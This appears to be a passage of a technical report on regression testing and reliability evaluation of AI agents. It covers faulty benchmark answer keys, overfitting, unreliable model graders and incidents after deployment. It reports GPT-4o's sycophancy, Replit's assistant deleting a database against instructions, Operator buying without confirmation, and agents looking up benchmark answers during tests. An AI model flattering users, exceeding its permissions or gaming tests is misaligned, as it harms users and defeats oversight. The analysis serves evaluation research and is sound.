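An airline that cannot accept a loss of more than one point can therefore calculate a confidence interval for the change in accuracy and release the new version only if the interval excludes a loss of more than one point. It should not rely on the absence of a significant result. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 4.1, so the new version passes. When the decision is based on the interval, a test with too few tasks usually blocks the release instead of letting it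 through.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* uses a two-sided version, which requires the whole interval to lie within one point of zero. This suits a conversion meant to leave the model unchanged. The airline's new version would fail because its interval includes improvements of more than one point.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much accuracy the FP8 copy of Llama 3.1 lost. Its measured accuracy was slightly above the original's, with a standard error of 0.19 points, so at 95% confidence its true loss is below about 0.3 points on tasks like these. This is strong evidence that any loss is small, but it doesn't prove that there is none. Kübler and colleagues point out that a copy that barely passes their test may still be slightly worse.

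Their claim that the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points is less secure. It rests on a larger Llama model that stored its intermediate results in 8 bits and lost 0.29 points over 20,282 tasks. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values was below 0.05. For this model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. This rule can have a false alarm rate of up to 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.017, so this model would not have been flagged.

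Using several tests does help, because an average can hide damage to one kind of task. Another compressed copy lost only 0.11 points overall, and the p-value was 0.21 when Kübler and colleagues pooled all the flips. A test based on the worst benchmark gave a p-value of 0.014.

To save time, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with a little randomness, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing such questions nearly halved the test while keeping 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. This works well for estimating an average loss, but it discards every task that the old version always solved. A negative flip on one of those tasks is the clearest sign that an update has broken something, so an airline should keep them in its regression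 tests even if they rarely affect the statistics.

A pass also applies only to the tasks in the set and others like them, and only if the answer keys are right and the new version hasn't trained on the answers. Each pass covers only one update. Suppose five successive updates each lower the agent's score by one point, and the airline checks each update using the test with 1,000 tasks and 23% power. There is about a one-in-four chance that all five would pass, leaving the agent five points worse than when it started. The airline would almost certainly detect the loss if it also compared the latest version with the original, as long as it can still run the original or has kept its results.

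## Audits of fixed test sets and graders

A fixed test set is only useful for comparing versions if a score on it keeps the same meaning, and the meaning can change even if nobody edits a file. The airline's cancellation tests could go wrong in five ways:

- Some answer keys are wrong, so an agent that follows the policy loses points.
- The tasks or their answers enter a model's training data, and the model passes from memory.
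- Engineers keep whichever prompt scores best on the set. After enough rounds, the prompt suits these tasks better than it suits customers.
- Every version passes nearly every task, so the score can't rise when the agent improves.
- The airline changes its fares or attracts different customers, and the tasks no longer resemble the requests it receives.

Wrong answer keys matter more as agents improve, because they cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

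### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. In one airline task, a customer's flight is delayed. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, but the customer wants neither. The answer key still requires a $150 certificate, so an agent passes only if it breaks the policy.

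Rabanser and colleagues cite this review as finding errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 instructions to the simulated customer too vague, so the count depends on what qualifies as an error. They estimate that errors limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the benchmark's retail tasks.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They learned of the earlier review only after finishing their own, so the similar totals are good evidence that about half the tasks are faulty.

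Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost never passed, especially those where stronger agents did worse. Language models then judged whether the recorded answers deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand. This method works well for finding answer keys that reject correct answers, but it is likely to miss tasks that accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (2026) looked for tasks that accept wrong answers in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing gets the same grade as one that completes the task correctly.

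Cuadron and colleagues then corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and retested three models. The table shows accuracy on the airline tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. The original gaps between models could be noise, but a 34-point gain is too large to be noise. An airline that replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 would have measured a six-point loss on the original tasks and a seven-point gain on the corrected ones.

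Cuadron and colleagues work at Amazon, and their paper also promotes their own safeguard, which makes an agent ask for confirmation before it changes anything. They say its benefits are consistently larger on the corrected tasks, but their results show this in only four of six comparisons. This conflict of interest matters less for the count of faulty tasks because of the second audit.

### How cleaning the set changed the reliability scores

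Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks and kept the other 26. Their colleagues at Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) published scores for 13 agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 clean ones. The averages below are calculated from HAL's *Benchmark* page for the full set and its page for the clean set.

| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
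| Tasks on which every run agreed | 52% | 52% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.77 |

(The second row is the pages' outcome consistency score. Every value matches a whole number of tasks out of 50 or 26, which indicates that both pages used the older formula.)

Consistency didn't change because a wrong answer key doesn't make an agent's behavior vary. An agent that refuses the $150 certificate every time will fail every time. Repeated runs therefore can't show that a key is wrong, although a task that a capable agent always fails is worth checking.

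Predictability rose the most, by 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues correctly explain that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key wrongly marks the solution as incorrect. But the gain doesn't mean that agents can tell which tasks they will fail. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would gain 0.14 from the rise in accuracy alone. The agents' ability to give their successes higher confidence than their failures rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

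Faulty tasks have a particularly large effect on pass^5. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had found faulty, average pass^5 for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that agents fail would raise the score even if the tasks were sound, so the reliability of the higher figure depends on how accurately the manual check identified faulty tasks.

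A clean test set can also leave out things that matter to the airline. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of their valid tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but customers got GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests, or 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their high failure rate. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, is also broken.

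OpenAI builds models that these benchmarks score, so it gains if people blame its models' failures on the test, or if a benchmark on which rivals do well falls out of use. The findings may still be right, and outsiders can check them where the tasks are public. But an audit that checks only failures can raise scores but not lower them, so a fairer audit would also check a random sample of passes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would not accept half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

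In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that doesn't develop the models it scores, corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Experts wrote the problems and most are unpublished, but the update still addressed errors in 42% of the set. The corrected version of the hardest tier has 43 problems instead of 50.

Before running any agent, evaluators can catch some faults with little effort by checking that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. When *Veritas* tried this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks. The paper attributes these failures to its own set-up, which shows that the computing environment is also part of a fixed test set. It also excluded two SWE-bench Verified tasks whose verdicts changed between repeats.

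### Memorised and leaked answers

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and a new version has memorised the answers to a tenth of them. Its accuracy rises to 82% and its pass^5 from 0.33 to 0.39, although it handles new requests no better. The new version passes the memorised tasks in every run, so it looks more consistent as well as more accurate. It may also look less robust, if rewording a task stops it from reproducing the memorised answer.

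OpenAI's February audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some SWE-bench Verified problems. An agent with tools can also look up answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's own dataset online, and coding agents found the later fix in a project's version history. Reviewers can see this in the record of the agent's actions, but not in a pass-or-fail score. Other errors lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated one model's result on a different benchmark by 16%.

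### Choosing the best of many versions

A team can overfit to a test set without training on it. Suppose engineers write 20 versions of the airline agent's instructions. Each version would handle 70% of all possible requests, but not the same 70%. Each also always gives the same result on a given task. The engineers test all 20 on the same 100 tasks and keep the version with the highest score.

If 20 systems each have a true accuracy of 70%, give the same answers on every run, and are tested on 100 tasks, their scores will vary around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The best of 20 such scores is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top system will score about 78%. It will get the same score if it is run again on the same tasks, but about 70% on new ones.

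Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each choice depends on earlier results from the same data. The expected bonus from picking the best of m equal versions is at most

√(2 ln m) × standard deviation of a score

The bonus grows slowly with the number of versions, so 200 versions would add roughly 12 points instead of 8. The size of the test set matters more. With 20 versions, the bonus is about 12 points on 50 tasks and less than half a point on 50,000.

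In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, where researchers had tuned models to the same two test sets for years. The team built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and by 11% to 14% for ImageNet.

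However, the ranking of the models largely held, and improvements on the old images came with larger improvements on the new ones. If years of tuning had caused the fall in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their result suggests that a heavily reused test set can still show which model is better when its absolute scores are no longer accurate.

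This is only partly reassuring for tests of agents. The original ImageNet comparison used 50,000 images, so choices that happened to suit those images could raise a score very little. A team that tries 20 prompts on the 26 clean airline tasks could much more easily mistake a lucky score for a real improvement. Agents may also be able to look up the answers, which the image classifiers couldn't do.

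### Scores near the ceiling and changing customers

If 4% of a test's answer keys reject correct answers, a perfect agent scores 96%. An agent that scores 95% can then gain at most one more point, and most of its apparent failures come from faulty keys. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some simple tasks, such as primary-school word problems. Before the cleaning, such failures were easy to dismiss as label errors.

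Saturation is a problem for measuring improvement but much less of one for detecting regressions, where tasks that always pass are the most useful. However, the old tasks may not cover the mistakes that a new version makes.

Tasks can also go out of date. Some of the excluded τ-bench tasks refer to dates that have passed, which makes the requested action impossible. A change in what customers request is harder to notice. Suppose 80% of the airline's test tasks are simple cancellations, which the agent handles correctly 95% of the time, and 20% are group bookings, which it handles correctly 60% of the time. Its score is 88%. If group bookings grow to half of all requests, the agent will handle only 77.5% of requests correctly, but its test score will still be 88%. The airline can correct the score by reweighting the stored results to match the new mix of requests, as long as it records each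 type separately. It can't do this for types of request that the set doesn't contain.

### Graders that change their verdicts

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often a model grader's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. Abel Yagubyan, an independent researcher, took 29 questions with two answers each and asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which answer was better. Each model judged every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. For each judge, this rate was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions and zero on at least eight others.

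Yagubyan takes 13.6% to mean that about one verdict in seven would change in a rerun. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, because either run could depart from the usual verdict. If ties are rare, that chance could average as much as 21% across these questions.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the 13.6% to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the rest to the provider's servers. Answer order is another possible cause, because the study shuffled it between trials. A judge that always chose the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time, and one question did have a rate of 50% at temperature 0. The study deliberately used answers of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary grading.

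A grader like this can make an unchanged agent appear to have regressed. Suppose the airline's agent gives exactly the same answers to 1,000 tasks before and after an update, and the grader independently gets 5% of its verdicts wrong each time. About 95 tasks will change result, and about 48 of them will look like negative flips. The average won't move much, because the errors in the two directions balance. If the agent's accuracy really does change, grader errors at this rate will shrink the measured change by a tenth, because the measured change is (1 − 2e) times the true one, where e is the grader's error rate.

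Replacing the grader can also shift the average score. Suppose 90% of the agent's answers are correct. The old grader fails 2% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. The new grader fails 6% of correct answers and passes 5% of wrong ones.

- Old grader: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 89.2%
- New grader: 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 85.1%

The airline would see the agent's score fall four points even though the agent had not changed. In Yagubyan's data, the two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions, so taking more votes from one judge doesn't remove this problem.

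### Graders that repeat the same mistake

Grading can also be repeatable and wrong. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four model graders with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which AI models played both counsellor and client. Each model grader scored each session three times, from 1 to 5, on overall quality and four specific skills.

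The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. The lowest values were for a skill called softening sustain talk, which means responding well when a client argues against changing. Scores for this skill varied little between sessions. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a 4 in all 18 of its ratings of one group of sessions. Low variation between sessions is enough to lower an ICC, so the low values don't necessarily mean the grading was erratic.

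All four graders scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Switching between those two graders would therefore change the average score for the same sessions by 0.76 points.

Three of the four graders also got the direction of a change wrong. In some sessions, the counsellor model had only a minimal instruction. In others, the same model had a detailed prompt that told it, for example, to reflect the client's words twice before each question. This is the average overall score for each:

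| Rated by | Minimal instruction | Detailed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |

A team that used GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 as its grader would have rejected the detailed prompt as a regression, although the experts considered it a clear improvement. All four graders agreed with the experts that the detailed prompt improved empathy and partnership, so the problem seems to have been the broad question about overall quality. There were only six sessions of each kind, and individual experts agreed poorly with one another, so these results are a warning rather than a general ranking of graders.

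Finding such errors requires comparing the grader's marks with people's. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical model that estimates the grader's effect and the tested system's performance together. This model can include known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from AI models in the grader's own family. However, a tester can't distinguish a harsh grader from a weak system unless a person has marked some of the same answers as the grader.

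*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost of that human marking. The method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and checks how well the grader agrees with other language models on each. People then mark the subset where agreement is closest to that on the full set. The method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and saved about $1,042 on one medical dataset. The saving should shrink if the other models disagree with the grader on different answers than people do, but the final estimate still comes from human labels.

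### Ways to renew a test set

Each remedy makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, or has some other cost.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tasks hidden | Memorised answers and tuning to the set | Outsiders can't find wrong keys |
| Replace some tasks regularly | Memorised answers, tuning, saturation and changing customers | New tasks need checking and may be easier or harder |
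| Generate variants from templates | Memorised answers and lookups | Every variant needs a correct key, and difficulty varies |
| Keep a stable core and refresh the rest | Comparison over time, with some protection from overfitting | Each part is smaller, so its score is noisier |
| Pin the grader's version and prompt | False regressions from a changed grader | Its mistakes stay, and a provider may withdraw it |

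Outsiders cannot check hidden test sets for errors, which is a serious drawback. Two groups could find the errors in τ-bench because anyone can read its tasks, and FrontierMath contained many errors while most of its problems were private. A reasonable compromise is to give independent auditors access to the hidden tasks. Kirgis and colleagues propose the same arrangement for agents' logs, and also propose a public register of each benchmark's known problems.

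Rabanser and colleagues prefer generated tests, in which a tester can rename fields, reorder responses or vary the rate of faults. Such tests are suitable for measuring robustness. To detect regressions between two versions of an agent, however, the tester must give both versions the same variants, or differences in difficulty will look like changes in the agent.

For most teams, the best choice is probably a test set that keeps a stable core of tasks and refreshes the rest. Scores on new tasks cannot be compared directly with past scores, so at each refresh the team should run both the old and new versions of the system on the new tasks. If updates keep raising the score on the core but not on fresh tasks, the team is probably overfitting to the core. A lower score on the fresh tasks is not enough to show this, since they may be harder, as Recht and colleagues' images were.

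This check for overfitting needs many tasks. With 200 tasks in each part and 12% of results flipping between versions, the gain on the core must exceed the gain on the fresh tasks by about seven percentage points to be statistically significant. A small team will therefore detect only severe overfitting unless it combines the results of several refreshes.

It is easiest to keep a grader unchanged if it is an open model that the team runs itself. When the grader has to be replaced, the team should have the old and new graders mark the same stored answers and have people check the disagreements. The team can also use stored answers to regrade the old version of the system after correcting an answer key.

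## Observations of deployed systems

An airline tests its AI agent to find out how it will treat customers, so a good test score should mean fewer failures in use. Checking this directly would require comparing the test scores of many systems with their later failure rates, but companies keep most of their usage data private. The evidence therefore consists mainly of individual cases in which somebody noticed that a deployed model had changed.

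### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known early case, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. The paper's first version used 500 numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

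Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test where the right answer is always yes, a model that switches its default answer from yes to no seems to lose an ability it may never have had.

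A revised version of the paper added 500 composite numbers. The accuracies below come from its breakdown of GPT-4's errors.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The two groups used different composites, so the overall fall of 33 points may not answer the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that labelled those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. That score is therefore weak evidence that the March version could identify primes, though the match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule. Chen and colleagues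 read its reasoning on eight numbers and found it mostly sound, apart from some mistakes in arithmetic.

GPT-4's behaviour had certainly changed. In March, telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it no longer followed that instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come mostly from an expensive first stage of training, and its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust afterwards. They see no evidence that GPT-4 lost any capability, but concede that this is little comfort to users whose prompts no longer work.

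A regression test should detect both kinds of change and let the tester tell them apart. For a yes-or-no task, that means including questions with each correct answer and reporting accuracy on each group. Storing the full outputs also helps. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put extra text around the code. Removing that text from the stored outputs and rerunning the tests shows whether the code itself got worse.

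### An update that users liked too much

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, including new training data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. The update also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

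Before release, scores on fixed test sets were generally fine. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users who get it with those of users who don't. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It now calls this the wrong decision.

More runs or more users in the A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, because sycophancy wins users' approval. The test was also not independent of the training, which had rewarded the same kind of approval. A perturbation test might have worked better. A tester could ask each factual question twice, with the user leaning towards a different answer each time, and count how often the model's answer changes to match the user's.

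OpenAI found the fault by monitoring early use, including user feedback, for two days after the release. It changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and restored the old version of the model over the next day or so. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

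### An unchanged model on faulty servers

A deployed system can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A change in how the system shared out traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
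- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. English answers might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors.
- Also from 25 August, new code for picking tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and settings.

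Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a first release to a small group, did not catch the faults. Anthropic says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test of the final result can miss them. Users began to complain in early August, but at first their reports looked like the normal variation in feedback. The complaints continued, so the company opened an investigation in late August. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different servers.

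An average over all requests can make such a fault very hard to detect. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds in 80% of runs on healthy servers and 60% on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a tester would need nearly a million independent runs before the fault and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 16% of requests go to faulty servers, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 runs before and after are enough. But a tester who can send tasks directly to each group of servers needs only about 80 runs per group, because the difference between the groups is 20 points.

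The runs also weren't independent. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-up requests there too. A few users therefore had repeated problems while others saw none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A tester with one session could have run the same task fifty times and found either no problem or a very large one.

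Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working set-ups from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Testing on those systems matters most for the routing fault, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 14 April that users were complaining about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the scaffold and its settings. The models and the service other companies use to access them were unaffected.

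The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic had tested the lower setting and accepted slightly worse results in return for much shorter waits. Many users disagreed with this trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the model itself was the same, but anyone who kept the default setting got a system Anthropic knew was slightly weaker.

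The second was a bug in how Claude Code deleted the model's old reasoning. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete that reasoning once, to save time, but it went on deleting reasoning at every later step. The agent therefore no longer had a record of why it was doing things, and it repeated itself. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. An ordinary test set would also have missed it, because its tasks rarely include an hour's pause.

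The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to write less, which limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't state how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were, and the worst of several noisy results will often look like a loss by chance. However, the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

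Of these cases, this one most clearly supports a larger regression test, because the evaluation that found the loss could have been run before the release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions. For changes that might make the agent less capable, it will also wait longer and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

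### What complaints can measure

In all three companies' cases described so far, users noticed the problem only after a release. Complaints are hard to use as a measure of reliability because they arrive late and their number depends on how many people use the system and how annoyed they are. A gradual release makes complaints easier to interpret, because users still on the old version provide a baseline from the same days.

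Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2.0% of the answers they rate, and a faulty update raises this to 2.3%. A company would need about 37,000 rated answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A large service can collect that many quickly, but a small airline may not be able to. The comparison also detects only faults that users dislike, which is why it failed for GPT-4o. An airline's customers would rarely complain about a cancellation that the policy should have prevented, so the airline has to check a sample of those conversations itself.

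### Detecting changes from outside

Customers whose programs send requests to a model through an API often can't tell whether the provider has changed the model. But they can check for changes by sending the same prompts at two different times and testing whether the distributions of answers differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets:

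distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

In the earlier example, an agent refuses half the time with one wording and always cancels with another, so the distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This test can therefore detect a change that Rauba and colleagues' test would probably miss.

Gao and colleagues developed a test that detects changes to a model from its answers. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median detection rate across types of change was 77.4%. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the model Meta had released. If the test's false alarm rate was 5%, chance would account for one or two of the eleven.

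Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use much less text. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates. Rounding and server load make these probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers average ten requests and use a permutation test to check whether the averages have changed.

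One study compared three methods on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had a little extra training, while others had some weights removed or random noise added. The detection score is the chance that a method rates an altered copy as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the tester compares | Detection score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
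|---|---|---|
| Answers to 25 prompts (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Success rates on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Token probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The difference in detection between the last two methods is small compared with its uncertainty, but one costs far less than the other. The cheaper method only works with services that return probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, do so.

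Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, most prompts give the same first token every time, and a small change to the model won't alter it. When two tokens are nearly tied, however, each appears in some of the answers, and a tiny change to the model can make one of them disappear. The researchers find these prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer.

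Three later answers to one prompt are too few to show that a tie between two tokens has broken. Even if both tokens are still equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time. With five prompts, the chance that every prompt gives three matching answers is only about 0.1% if the ties remain. Using three answers to each of five prompts, the method had a detection score of 0.90 and cost about $2.20 a year. The next best method that needs only text scored 0.61 at the same cost.

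The researchers then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Without such a log, an outsider can't tell whether the provider replaced the model, compressed it or moved it to other hardware. They also can't tell whether the answers got better or worse, so a detected change is a reason to rerun a fixed test set.

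The tests also need a strict rule for raising an alarm. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each service. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the answers had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then stayed away from it for as long.

Such a rule would probably miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong servers, there is only an 11% chance that at least one of 15 daily requests does. Monitoring the API also would not have detected the 2026 changes to Claude Code, which didn't affect the API, so a company that relies on a complete agent has to test the whole agent.

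### Would reliability metrics have given a warning?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind three well-known failures before release. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

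They match each failure with two kinds of test. For Replit, the tests measure the severity of errors and robustness to rewording. For Operator, they measure compliance with rules and consistency of actions. For the chatbot, they measure calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) and consistency of outcomes. But they made these matches after the failures and report no scores for the three systems.

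The compliance test is the most convincing, because a tester who checks whether an agent asks before buying is looking for the failure that occurred. The consistency scores are less convincing, because an agent that never asks for confirmation can take the same steps in every run and get a perfect score. So can a chatbot that always gives the same illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answers would have varied between users, but report no measurements.

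Their severity score could also understate a disaster like the deleted database. It is 1 minus the average weight of the violations, with a weight of 0.25 for a minor one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits 20 minor violations scores 0.75, while one that commits 19 and deletes a database scores 0.71. Reporting safety separately from the overall index doesn't prevent this, because the severity score is itself an average. The test could also miss the deletion. If it happens in one run in 1,000, five runs of each of 26 tasks have a 12% chance of including it.

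Someone who already knows how a system failed can nearly always find one metric among the twelve that fits the failure. A fair test of the metrics would set the warning thresholds in advance and score many systems, including those that later caused no trouble. If the test included only systems that failed, a metric that flagged every system would appear to predict every failure.

### The cases nobody hears about

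Public accounts of failures make pre-release tests look less effective than they are. Suppose 20 of a company's planned updates would harm users, and its tests block 15 of them. The other five are released. The company's reports on those five will show that all of them passed the tests, even though the tests caught three quarters of the harmful updates. The blocked updates leave no public record, and neither do releases with faults that nobody noticed.

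The accounts also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually open about their mistakes, but outsiders can't verify that a fault affected 16% of requests, or that a company never lowers quality to save computing power.

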